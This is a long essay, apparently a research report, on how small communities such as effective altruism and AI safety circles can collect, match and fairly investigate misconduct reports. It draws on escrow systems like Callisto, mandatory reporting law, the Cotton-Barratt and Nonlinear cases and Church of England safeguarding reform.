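The simplest way to connect reports is to have everyone bring them to the same person. The Community Health team collects reports this way, and many effective altruism conferences also have a contact person on site. Wise and colleagues ask people to send even "small data points" that may not be worth acting on by themselves. In one of their fictionalised examples, Aisha reports that James made remarks that came across as sexist. She thinks he was probably clueless and wants nothing done unless others complain. The team hears nothing more about James and takes no action.

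Aisha could report a minor incident without starting a fight, and the team would have recognised James's name if it had come up again. A contact can also respond at once when one report is enough to act on. In another example, a man upsets Marc by harshly criticising his career plans. The team tells the man that Marc is upset, and he apologises.

The design's weakness is that it depends on trust in one or two people. Someone who thinks the contact is too close to the accused won't report to her, as critics feared after Wise's handling of the complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the contact leaves without good notes, the connections between old reports may be lost. There is little evidence on how well such contacts work. In the military, 87% of the women who reported unwanted sexual contact had dealt with a specialist coordinator, and 67% were satisfied with the support, according to the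 Department of War. Those figures leave out everyone who didn't report.

### Anonymous forms and outside hotlines

An anonymous form removes the fear of exposure, and a community can set one up in an afternoon. But its reports are harder to use, because nobody can ask the sender a question, and two messages about one man may come from two victims or from one determined enemy. NAVEX, which runs reporting lines for employers, publishes yearly benchmarks in which investigators substantiate roughly a third of anonymous reports and roughly half of named ones. Some of that gap may come from investigations that stall because questions go unanswered. A form can easily fix part of this by giving the sender a code that lets them return to read questions and reply.

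An outside hotline is more independent, which matters most when a complaint concerns the people in charge. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined the use of such hotlines at about a thousand American companies. Firms with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Staff at those firms probably trusted the hotline, and managers probably dealt with problems early, but well-run firms may just have had both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

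Some hotlines don't connect reports at all. The US military's Safe Helpline had 18,999 users in the 2025 fiscal year, and its staff don't record anything that could identify them. This makes it a good place for a frightened person to start, but if three callers described the same sergeant on different nights, the helpline would have no record linking their reports. A community that hires an outside line has to decide in advance whether the operator will keep the names of the accused, and who may see them.

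### A legal duty to report

Governments can require certain people to report what they learn instead of leaving the decision to them. Nearly all such laws protect children. Western Australia introduced a duty to report child sexual abuse in 2009, and in 2016 Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before with the four years after.

| Western Australia, yearly average | Before the duty | After the duty |
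|---|---|---|
| Reports by people the law covers | 662 | 2,448 |
| Reports investigated | 451 | 1,363 |
| Reports substantiated | 160 | 327 |
| Substantiated, as a share of reports | 24% | 13% |

Authorities identified about twice as many abused children, but they received nearly four times as many reports and confirmed a smaller share of them. Investigators also struggled to keep up in the first two years. Grace Ho and colleagues reported in 2017 that American states that required every adult to report did not confirm more physical abuse than states that limited the duty to professionals. A duty to report seems to help most when it falls on people who see many children and know what to look for.

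In England, the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) recommended a legal duty to report abuse in October 2022. It had heard from many survivors who told a responsible adult and saw nothing happen, often because the institution put its reputation first. The duty would cover people who work with children or hold positions of trust over them, and would apply when a child or an abuser disclosed abuse to them, when they witnessed it, or when they saw recognised signs of it. Failing to report disclosed or witnessed abuse would be a crime, and the duty would have no exception for religious confession.

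The law that Parliament passed in April 2026 is narrower. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), people in regulated activity with children, such as teachers, doctors and sports coaches, must tell the police or local authority if they witness abuse or if a child or an abuser tells them about it. Recognised signs of abuse alone do not trigger the duty. Failing to report is not a crime, but it can lead to a ban on working with children. Ministers had earlier signalled criminal penalties (Family Law, *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward*), but the government decided these would deter volunteers. Anyone who deliberately stops another person from reporting can go to prison for up to seven years. The duty does not cover disclosures in confession (Birrell, 2026, *New law says clergy ‘not legally bound to report’ disclosures of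 abuse*). The duty will start no earlier than April 2027.

The act will probably cover staff on residential summer programmes for teenagers in England, which some groups in these communities have run, but it will not apply to conferences for adults. The case for compulsory reporting is much weaker for adults, because an adult who has decided not to involve the authorities may have good reasons. Many American universities require most employees to pass on any student's disclosure of sexual assault. Kathryn Holland and colleagues reviewed these policies in 2018 and found little evidence that the policies helped survivors, and some reason to think that students would stop confiding in staff.

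### Sealed reports that open on a match

An information escrow is a sealed report that is released only when a set condition is met. In the version Ayres and Unkovic proposed for harassment, a victim leaves a written account with a trusted agent. The agent holds the account until a second person deposits a complaint about the same man, then sends both to the authorities. The victim can still complain openly at any time.

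This removes much of the risk of reporting first, since nobody sees a lone complaint. It also makes the complaints better evidence. Each victim writes without knowing whether anyone else has, so two accounts of the same unusual behaviour are independent unless the victims colluded. Victims also write soon after the event, while their memories are fresh.

The accused has no such record and may learn of several detailed complaints years later, when he can no longer reconstruct where he was. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear a complaint deposit their own accounts too, but they accept that this can't help someone accused over an invented event, who would have had no reason to write anything down.

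An escrow can also reduce investigations if people who would have complained openly file sealed complaints instead and no match comes. Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harassed between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow, that 5% of those would switch to the escrow, and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use it. With the escrow, a harassing professor's average chance of being investigated rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. But about 74% of the sealed complaints never found a match, and professors who harassed only one student became slightly less likely to be investigated. When they assumed instead that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow made investigations slightly less likely overall. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the direction of these results is more reliable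 than their size.

Callisto, an American charity, runs the best-known working version. A survivor opens an account with a university email address, then enters the state where the incident happened, their own contact details, and something that uniquely identifies the offender, such as a phone number or a social media handle. The system encrypts the entry and compares identifiers. When two entries match, a legal counsellor checks the match and contacts each survivor separately to explain the options. The survivors then decide whether to speak to each other, go to the university or the police, or do nothing. Callisto does not report anything itself, whereas Ayres and Unkovic's agent would file the complaint.

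Callisto suits a scattered community because the offender need not belong to a university and the incident can have happened anywhere. In Probable Causation's *Spurring scalable innovation*, the economist Jennifer Doleac points out that when a professor harasses someone from another university at a conference, each university's office may think the case is not its responsibility. Callisto could connect two such victims. But a survivor needs a university address to open an account, which shuts out most people who work at AI safety organisations unless they signed up as students. Callisto's founders also expected universities to fund the service, but Doleac writes that universities did not want to pay for bad news about their own students, and it now relies on donations.

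There are few published figures on matches. During a two-year pilot, 15% of the entries in Callisto's matching system matched another entry. Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that the system has been open to every American college since 2023 and has since identified groups of three or more survivors who named the same person, but gives no totals.

The US military publishes more about its own escrow, called Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH). Between August 2019 and September 2025 it received 3,571 submissions and produced 203 matches, with 572 submissions and 48 matches in the final year. These figures aren't comparable with Callisto's 15%, because a CATCH match can link an entry to an open investigation as well as to another entry. Investigators compare the entries by hand, according to the Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office's *Commander Fact Sheet* (2026). After a match, the victim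 can join an investigation or decline. Commanders may not search the system for a name or count an entry against a suspect who is up for promotion, which gives some protection to a suspect who has had no chance to reply.

### Why uptake decides whether an escrow works

Suppose a man has harassed five people and each independently files a report with probability 0.2. The chance that none files is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance of at least two reports, the number the escrow requires, is therefore about 26%. If each victim files with probability 0.5, it is about 81%.

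The table adds two harder cases. In one, the man has only two victims. In the other, he has five, but the community has two escrows that do not share entries, and each victim who files picks one at random.

| Chance that each victim files | Two victims, one escrow | Five victims, one escrow | Five victims, two separate escrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 26% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 81% | 66% |

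The first row uses the share of harassed students in the 2005 survey who told their college. If victims used an escrow that rarely, it would almost never find a match, however good its encryption. The real odds probably differ, because victims who know one another may file together, and two people may identify the same man by different accounts.

A decentralised community should therefore be wary of building several escrows. If each conference, forum and funder had its own, reports would stay as scattered as they are now. One shared system, or an existing one that agreed to admit members without university addresses, would be more likely to connect them. Even then, with perhaps a few dozen complaints a year, matches would be rare. In a community this size, a trusted contact who keeps good notes may connect as many reports as an escrow would, and she can also act on a single serious one. An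 escrow is most useful for people who would never approach her, but it should not be used to report a threat of violence.

### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Several people warned leaders of effective altruism about Sam Bankman-Fried, but the warnings had little effect. In April 2018 a group of staff left Alameda Research, which he had co-founded a few months earlier. Tara Mac Aulay, another co-founder and a former head of CEA, later wrote that they had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

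In a second article for TIME, in March 2023, Charlotte Alter reported that former colleagues had taken their concerns to the movement's leaders in 2018 and 2019. At least three people warned the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders. Nick Beckstead, then a trustee of CEA, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also received warnings. Alter's sources said that MacAskill and Beckstead had heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, refused ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. By these accounts, the leaders treated the dispute much like an ordinary start-up quarrel. Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and MacAskill advised it. Both resigned when FTX collapsed. MacAskill told TIME that he would not discuss his recollections while an investigation was under way, and he has since said that he did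 not suspect fraud.

Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, had hired the law firm Mintz to conduct that investigation. In December 2023 the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. It published no further details, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who had spoken to the investigators. Britain's Charity Commission also investigated the charity and concluded that its trustees had acted properly to protect its money after the collapse. Neither inquiry led to a published account of how the recipients had weighed the warnings.

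The former colleagues told TIME that they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale, so even a diligent listener in 2018 could hardly have predicted one. But their warnings were specific enough to justify asking for audited accounts before anyone set up a charitable fund that depended on his money. An escrow would have added nothing, because these complainants already knew one another and had already spoken. They needed someone whose job was to record the complaints, check what could be checked, and tell whoever next proposed to rely on him, and none of the prominent people they went to had that job.

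### Promising confidentiality and acting on a pattern

People will tell a contact more if she promises secrecy, but the promise limits what she can do with the information. Wise illustrated this in 2022 with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. A former partner said that Steve had intimidated her during an argument. Someone from his old city said he had a bad reputation in several groups there, and a local member said he had pressed them to let him stay at their house. Wise barred Steve from CEA's conferences but could not tell him why, because none of these people wanted him to know who had spoken.

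This protected other people at those events if the reports were accurate, but Steve had no way to correct them if they were distorted. Wise writes that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view of a case considerably. Describing the allegations without names would not have solved the problem, because a man who hears that he frightened someone during an argument will usually know whom he argued with.

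Unlike some universities, Wise would not break a confidence even for the good of the community, because she thought the person who confided, and everyone they talked to, would report less in future. Nobody has measured how large that effect is in a community like hers. The military offers a partial test, because it lets victims choose between an unrestricted report and a restricted one, which is confidential and triggers no investigation. Restricted reports made up about 25% of the total in 2015 and 37% in 2025, so the option appeals to people. In 2025, service members initially made 3,574 restricted reports, and 17% of those became unrestricted by the end of the count. The people who made the other 83% received support, but their reports led to no investigation. It is unclear how many of them would have said nothing without the confidential option.

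The contact avoids much of the conflict by asking about future reports during the first conversation, as the team did with Aisha. She can ask whether she may get back in touch if someone else complains, whether she may then tell the other person that they are not alone, and which steps she may take without asking again. Before she hears any details, she should also explain which facts she would have to pass on regardless, such as a serious risk to someone's life. She should record the answers and a way to reach the reporter, because a second report may come years later. CATCH allows its staff to contact a victim about a possible match for up to ten years.

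## Investigating an allegation fairly

A contact who has permission to act on a report still has to find out whether it is true. English courts have long required anyone who judges another person to hear both sides and to have no stake in the case. Employers, universities and professional bodies base most of their procedures on these two rules. A well-meaning volunteer who looks into a complaint about a friend can easily break both.

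### The steps of an inquiry

Somebody must be responsible for opening an inquiry, even when nobody has formally complained. That person starts by writing down the question, such as whether Tom kept messaging Priya after she asked him to stop. A vaguer brief, such as "look into Tom", easily turns into a search for anything bad about him. If the police are already involved, the organisation consults them before interviewing anyone, because clumsy early questioning can spoil a prosecution. The organisation also saves the relevant messages and takes temporary precautions that don't presume a result, such as giving Tom and Priya different shifts at an event.

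The organisation then picks an investigator without a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could sway their judgement or give others reason to suspect it had. Friends, partners, housemates and known enemies of either side are poor choices, as is anyone who depends on the accused for a salary, grant or visa. In a small community almost everyone has some tie to everyone else, so excluding every acquaintance would leave nobody to investigate. It is more practical for the investigator to tell both sides about any tie and hand the case to someone else if either has a sensible objection.

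The investigator should tell the accused person about the allegation after securing the evidence and well before anyone reaches a conclusion. The accused needs to know what the complainant says happened, roughly when and where, and what supports it, because a claim as vague as "several people feel unsafe around you" can't be answered. The investigator should also allow them time to find their own messages and witnesses, perhaps two weeks if the events are a year old, and clearly warn them not to contact or punish the complainant.

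It is hard to let the accused answer a report when the complainant wants to stay anonymous. In Wise's composite case, "Steve" could not learn why she had barred him. A reasonable compromise is to treat a report that the accused cannot answer as a lead, which may justify more questions or a mild precaution but not a finding of guilt.

In a fair investigation, one person gathers the evidence and another decides what it proves. Acas, the British body that advises on workplace disputes, recommends this split in its disciplinary code when an employer is large enough, along with an appeal to a manager who has not been involved. The complainant needs a right of appeal as much as the accused does, because inquiries can also miss misconduct.

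"Independent" can therefore mean several things, and an organisation may have one kind of independence without the others.

| Role | What independence requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | No close tie to either side and no stake in the result | A friend of the accused takes the complaint |
| Decision-maker | Did not gather the evidence and does not answer to the accused | A board judges one of its own members |
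| Paymaster | Cannot end the work because it dislikes the findings | An organisation dismisses its own watchdog |
| Reviewer | Took no part in the first decision | The manager who approved the outcome hears the appeal |

An outside law firm meets the criterion in the first row. But its client usually sets the questions, pays the bill and decides how much of the report others can read.

### How sure the decision-maker has to be

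A standard of proof sets how confident a decision-maker must be before treating an allegation as true. Criminal courts must be sure or, in the older phrase, satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts use the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Some American tribunals use a standard in between, called clear and convincing evidence. Professional bodies in Britain have moved towards the civil standard. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, adopted it in 2008, and the tribunal that disciplines solicitors in England and Wales followed in 2019.

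Different decisions call for different standards of evidence because the harms of a mistake differ. Let p be the probability that the allegation is true, given all the evidence. Let A be the harm of acting on a false allegation, and B the harm of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and doing nothing has an expected harm of p × B. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than A / (A + B).

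If wrongly punishing someone is as bad as wrongly letting them go, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to what people usually mean by the criminal standard. If the decision is whether someone should mentor students this summer, and losing the role unfairly would do a quarter as much harm as leaving a harasser in it, the threshold falls to 20%.

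The formula assumes that acting would prevent the whole harm, which it rarely would, and nobody can measure A or B. A decision-maker who dislikes the accused can also adjust both to get the answer they want. This is a good reason to set the standard for each type of measure before any case arises, and to describe precautions and findings in different terms. An organiser who withdraws a mentoring role because they see a 20% chance that the mentor harassed someone should not let others believe that the harassment has been established.

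### The complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, one of two linked charities that then housed CEA. He resigned on 11 February 2023, eight days after Alter had described his conduct in TIME without naming him. The boards of the two charities commissioned an inquiry led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. It covered his behaviour and how the Community Health team had handled earlier complaints. The boards published their conclusions in 2024.

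The boards agreed unanimously that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several of the women were upset by how often he did so and by what he said. In at least one case he kept trying to contact the woman after she had asked him to stop. Some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. He had stepped back from at least one professional decision because of such an interest, but did not do so consistently. Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later incidents. The boards called his behaviour sexual misconduct and concluded that he should have foreseen at least part of the harm.

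The boards barred him from their activities for two years from the date of his resignation. The ban covered jobs, volunteering, events, retreats and membership of shared offices, though he could still post on the EA Forum and attend a specific meeting in an office if a member invited him. Before returning, he had to complete training on sexual misconduct, and even after February 2025 he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or join a shared office. The boards also wanted to see any grant application he made to their projects so they could veto it.

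The boards criticized the Community Health team mostly for lacking rules. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and the team had no formal way to pass the case to someone else. The boards had no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but the appearance of bias damaged confidence in her work. The team also had no policy on when to tell the boards. Wise had told two people who were on or close to the boards, but in other capacities. She approached the philosopher Toby Ord, a trustee, in his role as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at their research institute. She also told Nicole Ross, her own colleague and later her manager, who knew only part of the story. The full boards heard from Wise only after the TIME article.

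The team had also made too little effort to hear from at least one of the women, given that the reports might form a pattern and that he was influential. The boards considered dismissing or suspending staff but decided that neither the intent nor the effect of the mistakes warranted it. They ordered written policies on conflicts of interest and escalation, subject to their lawyers' approval. They also began asking the team about trustee candidates before appointing them.

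Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions. He wrote that his actions had been "wrong and harmful" and that the findings gave a broadly accurate overall impression. He had told the boards that the finding about continued contact confused him, and he published a document giving his view of each point. He also said he would avoid romance in the community altogether.

Wise apologised too, and her regrets are a useful guide for anyone in her position. She wished she had asked the women whether she could consult a colleague or hand over the case. When Cotton-Barratt told her he thought he had made someone uncomfortable, she did not ask the woman for her account, and so missed things that came out only in the inquiry. She also regretted not telling him clearly enough what to change and not thinking through the implications of his being on the board.

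The team now usually assigns more than one person to a case, and a system flags complaints about the same individual that reach different caseworkers. In one recent difficult case, two caseworkers wrote their proposals separately before comparing them. This should help when one of them has misread the accused, but it would help less if both relied on the accused for funding. In 2024 the team was still working out how to find an outsider willing to judge complaints about its own leaders.

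The inquiry was far more independent than Wise's handling of the original complaints, though only in some respects. Outsiders did the interviews and read messages from the time. Ross, who sat on the American board, took no part in that board's decision. But the boards were judging a man who had recently been a trustee and staff they were responsible for, and their own organisations had commissioned the inquiry. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report. The women who gave evidence could not check how the investigators had summarised it, while Cotton-Barratt and the team saw a draft of the public statement and got minor changes made.

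Secrecy also made the case harder for readers to judge. The boards withheld details that might identify the women, and warned readers to change their opinions less than they would with the full evidence. In the comments, a woman whom Cotton-Barratt had once helped out of a manipulative situation argued that his conduct came from clumsiness and scruples rather than predation. Another commenter answered that such praise discourages women from complaining. Neither could settle the matter from the list of conclusions they were given. The boards' choice still seems right to me in substance, because witnesses who had come forward voluntarily had asked for anonymity, and a fuller account would have made the next inquiry harder to run.

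### A second case at CEA

The new policies did not prevent another failure. Frances Lorenz, one of the three volunteers now collecting reports in AI safety, described it in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026), posted on the EA Forum on 27 February. A colleague she calls Riley wrote the document of complaints that reached HR in November 2024, and also sent it to the chief executive and three others. In it he described her rape, which had nothing to do with work, and speculated about her mental health. At least eleven people in an organisation of about fifty eventually had access to it. None of the recipients reported it, and she learned of it only because one of them told her privately. As she understands it, the Community Health team tried to step in and CEA answered that this was a matter for HR.

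After Lorenz complained in August 2025, CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer concluded that the facts amounted to harassment. Lorenz had asked to see the document before that decision, even with parts blacked out, but never received more than a summary. The right to reply is usually discussed as a protection for the accused, but a complainant who can't see the main evidence would also struggle to say what is missing from it.

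CEA then issued a no-contact order. Riley kept his job, worked in the same office as Lorenz and could attend the conferences she organised. Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board, which appointed a second investigator. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Lorenz has stressed that the investigator thought managers had failed to recognise the harassment, and that he saw no evidence they had recognised it and ignored it.

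Robinson contacted her on the day the investigator shared his report and sent her a written apology after the appeal. She and CEA reached a settlement without a confidentiality clause. Riley left CEA, and CEA hired an experienced HR manager. Robinson replied publicly that the document had focused on Riley's complaints about a colleague, that an employer must treat such complaints confidentially, and that staff had followed a standard HR process too narrowly to notice the harm in front of them. He accepted that CEA should have opened an investigation without waiting for her.

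Lorenz objected that the document had been shared too widely to count as a confidential complaint. She also asked why the two inquiries had led to such different outcomes when both had found harassment. She had meanwhile told the board she would write about the case, and a senior member of the community had contacted Robinson on her behalf. Robinson said legal limits prevented him from disclosing more, so outsiders can't tell whether the second report, the prospect of publicity or something else changed the outcome.

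The case is a good argument for handling a complaint separately from the conduct of the person making it. HR could have kept Riley's grievance confidential, stopped him circulating the document, and opened a second file on what he had written about Lorenz. Much also depended on the appeal. Sarah Gokhale, another of the three volunteers, left CEA over its handling of the matter. Lorenz and her colleagues wrote in October that Gokhale's critical exit interview never reached the leadership.

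### Nonlinear and the volunteer investigator

In 2023 a member of the community investigated Nonlinear, a small group that helped start AI safety projects, although he had no authority over it. Two former workers, who used the names Alice and Chloe, had been telling people since mid-2022 that they had been miserable there. They spoke to CEA but asked it not to tell Nonlinear, and were unwilling to write publicly. CEA stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences, so the founders were losing opportunities over complaints they had not seen.

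Ben Pace worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, and managed a shared office that Nonlinear's founders asked to visit in early 2023. He let them come, but he was not satisfied with one founder's answers to his questions. Over the next six months he interviewed people with the openly stated aim of finding negative information about Nonlinear. He later put his own time at 320 hours, and his colleague Oliver Habryka estimated close to a thousand hours for the whole office.

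Less than a week before the agreed publication date, Pace sent the founders a list of concerns. About 60 hours before publication, they told him in a three-hour conversation that some of its claims were exaggerated and others made up. They asked for a week to assemble evidence. He and Habryka refused, even after the founders threatened to sue. Spencer Greenberg, a well-known member of the community who had obtained a draft, warned of errors, and Pace corrected some. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another passage, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change it. The post appeared on 7 September 2023. Pace then paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each.

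Nonlinear published its full rebuttal on 12 December, with contracts, bank transfers and screenshots. Some corrections were small, such as the number of staff and interns, which Pace had put at about seven and Nonlinear put at 21. Others, such as those about Chloe's pay, affected the substance. Pace had reported that she agreed verbally to a package worth about $75,000 a year but received only $1,000 a month plus her expenses. Nonlinear produced a written contract that offered $1,000 a month plus living costs. The contract doesn't settle whether those benefits were worth what she had expected, but readers of the original post should have known it existed.

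The strongest point in Nonlinear's favour is that Pace spent months with the accounts of two of the only five people who had witnessed most of the disputed events but, apart from an early conversation, just a few hours with the other three. Interviewing more third parties could not make up for that, because they were mostly repeating what one side had told them. The founders were offering documents that could prove specific sentences wrong, and a week's delay would have been short compared with six months of work.

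Lightcone's best argument for publishing starts with the failure of other approaches. The complaints had circulated for over a year, the official team could not raise them with Nonlinear without permission, and neither woman would write under her own name. Habryka saw the threat to sue as an attempt at intimidation, which made delay look dangerous. Sources who have agreed to a publication date may also withdraw if the accused has more time to pressure them. Despite its faults, publication finally gave Nonlinear specific claims to answer in front of the people who had been avoiding it.

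That is a good reason to investigate and to withhold the sources' names for as long as possible, but a weaker reason to refuse Nonlinear the week it asked for. Pace could have sent the factual claims about pay, staffing and contracts months earlier, since Nonlinear would easily have guessed who had complained whenever the list arrived. He could also have given the finished draft to a third party to publish on a fixed date, regardless of any pressure that followed.

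The payments are a separate problem. Many newspapers refuse to pay sources because money gives people a reason to tell a more dramatic story. A payment after publication can't have that effect unless the source expected it, and the two people paid had some claim to support after losing months to the matter. An investigator who wants to compensate witnesses would do better to let somebody else decide the amount, and to pay it whether or not the findings support their accounts.

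Volunteers can investigate cases that an institution won't, but they usually fill every role in the table above themselves. Pace gathered the evidence, judged it and decided when to publish, all on his employer's time. After hundreds of hours of work, almost anyone would find it hard to treat a late objection as a reason to stop. An editor who had done none of the interviews and had the power to postpone publication could have read Greenberg's messages with less to lose.

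In closing notes a week after his post, Pace argued that the Community Health team was doing too little to police the community. Chana Messinger replied for the team that it sometimes declines to act because it lacks permission to ask for the other side, or because acting would take too much time and carry too much legal risk. She said public write-ups are rare for much the same reason, citing Pace's remark about how hard it had been to spend less time on his. She added that the team could sometimes revisit a case. It is fair not to act when the team can't ask for the other side, but the lack of permission left Nonlinear in the worst position, excluded from a platform because of complaints that nobody had tested. The team would have done better to press Alice and Chloe for permission before CEA took even that step.

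### The Church of England's attempt at independence

The Church of England has argued for years about whether an institution can investigate its own people. Much of the recent argument stems from the case of John Smyth, a barrister who was prominent in Christian holiday camps for boys from English private schools. In November 2024 Keith Makin, a former director of social services, published a review that the Church had commissioned five years earlier. He found that Smyth had abused more than 100 boys and young men in Britain and southern Africa, and had beaten many of them savagely.

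In 1982 Mark Ruston, a clergyman close to the camps, spoke to victims and described Smyth's beatings in a confidential report for a handful of leaders. The leaders pressed Smyth to keep away from the young men but did not go to the police. In 1984 he moved to Zimbabwe, where he ran more camps and abused more boys. Makin concluded that the report's recipients had taken part in a cover-up. Ruston had got the facts largely right, so better interviewing would have changed little. Friends and colleagues who wanted to protect the camps decided what to do with his report, and nobody outside their circle could review the decision.

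Senior figures in the Church learned of the allegations again in 2013, and Makin found that they failed to pursue them properly. Smyth died in 2018 without standing trial in Britain. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, had said he believed at the time that the police knew and the matter would take its course. He resigned within days of the review (Christian Today, *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review*). In June 2026 the Church confirmed that it accepted 24 of Makin's 27 recommendations in full and three in part (Law & Religion UK, *Recommendations on Makin Review*, 2026).

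By then the Church had already set up and closed one independent watchdog. The Archbishops' Council, a central executive body, had created an Independent Safeguarding Board to scrutinise the Church's work, but ended its members' contracts in June 2023 after relations broke down. Christian Today's *Review into Church of England's Independent Safeguarding Board finds serious flaws* describes the subsequent inquiry by the barrister Sarah Wilkinson. Whoever was right in the dispute, a watchdog is not independent if the body it scrutinises can remove its members when relations break down.

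The archbishops then asked Alexis Jay, who had chaired the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, to design a stronger system. In February 2024 she proposed two new charities outside the Church's control. One would employ all the safeguarding staff, including those who worked for the 42 dioceses (the regions that bishops oversee). The other would scrutinise the first.

In February 2025 the General Synod, the Church's elected legislature, chose a more limited change, which Church Times' *Dame Christine Ryan to lead Safeguarding Structures Programme Board* (2025) calls a partial outsourcing. The national team would move to a new charity and an outside body would scrutinise the system, but local staff would stay with their dioceses. Members also asked for more work on the fuller model. Martin Sewell, a lay member, predicted that survivors would feel the decision as a "gut-punch", according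 to Christian Today's *Has the Church of England kicked independent safeguarding into the long grass?* Joanne Grenfell, the lead bishop for safeguarding, called it a missed opportunity.

Supporters of full independence argue that a bishop can't be both pastor and judge to the same priest. A survivor who has lost faith in the Church may never report to someone it employs, however good that person is. The work is also uneven because the 42 dioceses are separate employers. Internal inquiries also continue to go wrong. In July 2026 an outside review concluded that a national safeguarding investigation had left a woman who reported abuse by clergy "further traumatised", according to Christian Today's *Independent review finds Church of England safeguarding response re-traumatised abuse survivor*.

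Opponents answer that safeguarding staff do most of their good before any complaint is made, by knowing the parishes and answering churchwardens' awkward questions. Staff employed by a distant charity might hear less. The trustees of each diocese would also remain legally responsible for safety, whoever employed the staff. In the February 2026 debate, Michaela Suckling of Sheffield cited Doncaster, where the council had moved children's services to an independent body and, in her view, wasted money on a change that failed. Philip North, the Bishop of Blackburn, said many independent safeguarding professionals had advised against the full transfer.

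These objections apply mainly to prevention and advice. They are much weaker against moving investigations and appeals outside the institution, because knowing everybody in the parish is as likely to hinder that work as to help it. A church could keep the staff who train volunteers and still send any complaint about a bishop to outsiders. A conference team could do the same with a complaint about a trustee.

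The plan that the Synod endorsed in 2026 would make safeguarding partly independent of the Church. Christine Ryan, a former chair of the schools inspectorate Ofsted, proposed a national charity provisionally called the Independent Safeguarding Authority. Members backed it by 354 votes to 1, according to Church Times' *General Synod Digest* (2026). Most of its board members would not be Church officers, and its chief safeguarding officer would answer to both the board and an external regulator. According to Anglican Ink's *General Synod approves motion to strengthen safeguarding* (2026), the officer would hold "protected" powers so that Church leaders could not interfere in day-to-day decisions.

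Local staff would remain accountable to their dioceses. The Synod rejected an amendment requiring detailed options by July 2027 for transferring them, and another setting an 18-month deadline for legislation. Ian Johnston of Portsmouth complained that the new authority would have no power to make the Church comply with its decisions. Without that power, the Church could ignore an independent finding and leave people unprotected. Brendan Biggs of Bristol wanted the body that hears complaints about safeguarding decisions to be separate from the one that makes them, like the independent reviewer in the last row of the table.

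In June 2026 the House of Commons approved the Clergy Conduct Measure without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Delegated Legislation* (2026). The measure replaces the Church's disciplinary law of 2003 and sorts complaints into grievances, misconduct and serious misconduct. The safeguarding authority does not yet exist, nearly three years after Jay proposed it. The Archbishops' Council has approved a detailed design for the new structures and a national complaints process with access to an independent complaints body, according to Thinking Anglicans, a church news site. A new chair has taken over the programme from Ryan, and consultation on the design continued into the autumn. A newly elected Synod began its five-year term on 17 November, as Evangelicals Now's *General Synod* reported, and Parliament must still give final approval to the reforms.

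## Deciding whom to exclude, from what and for how long

An investigator may establish that a man kept messaging a woman after she asked him to stop, but the organisers of next month's retreat still have to decide whether he can come. Such decisions easily turn into arguments about whether he belongs in the community at all. According to *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, an essay on LessWrong, the two sides rarely disagree about what happened. They fight over the characters of the accused and the accuser, and how much the accusation matters in light of both. That is too strong as a general rule, since Nonlinear and its critics disagreed about many facts, but it helps explain why so many disputes feel all-or-nothing. They feel less so when organisers have options besides admitting or excluding the accused.

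### Choosing among measures

| Measure | What it may prevent | What it costs a harmless person |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Repetition by someone who had not understood, or thought nobody would object | Embarrassment |
| Conditions, such as staying away from the complainant | Harm in a setting where it has already happened | Inconvenience, and some gossip |
| Removal from positions of power | Pressure on students, applicants or staff who can't easily refuse | A role, and sometimes income |
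| Ban from overnight events | Harm late at night, when people are tired, drunk or far from home | A few retreats a year |
| Ban from everything one gatekeeper runs | Meeting new people through that gatekeeper | Much of a career, if the gatekeeper is large |
| Public expulsion | Some harm elsewhere too, because outsiders learn of it | A reputation, for as long as the page stays online |

Organisers can combine these measures. Cotton-Barratt's two-year ban came with limits on overnight events and shared offices that could outlast it. The right measure depends mostly on how the harm happens. Someone who propositions the students he mentors should lose the mentoring role first. Taking away a role would not make someone who gropes strangers at parties any less dangerous. Removing a person from power is often the best option in the table, because it protects the people least able to protect themselves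 and nobody is entitled to supervise others.

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*, a set of expert recommendations to the bodies that license American doctors, advises boards to keep good records even of complaints on which they took no action. Without a record of earlier complaints and warnings, a board may treat a repeated offence as the first. The paper also advises boards to consider revoking a doctor's licence for repeated lesser acts, especially after attempts to correct the behaviour. Sexual violations by doctors nearly always follow smaller ones, such as inappropriate comments, although many doctors who make such comments go no further.

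### How likely the danger has to be

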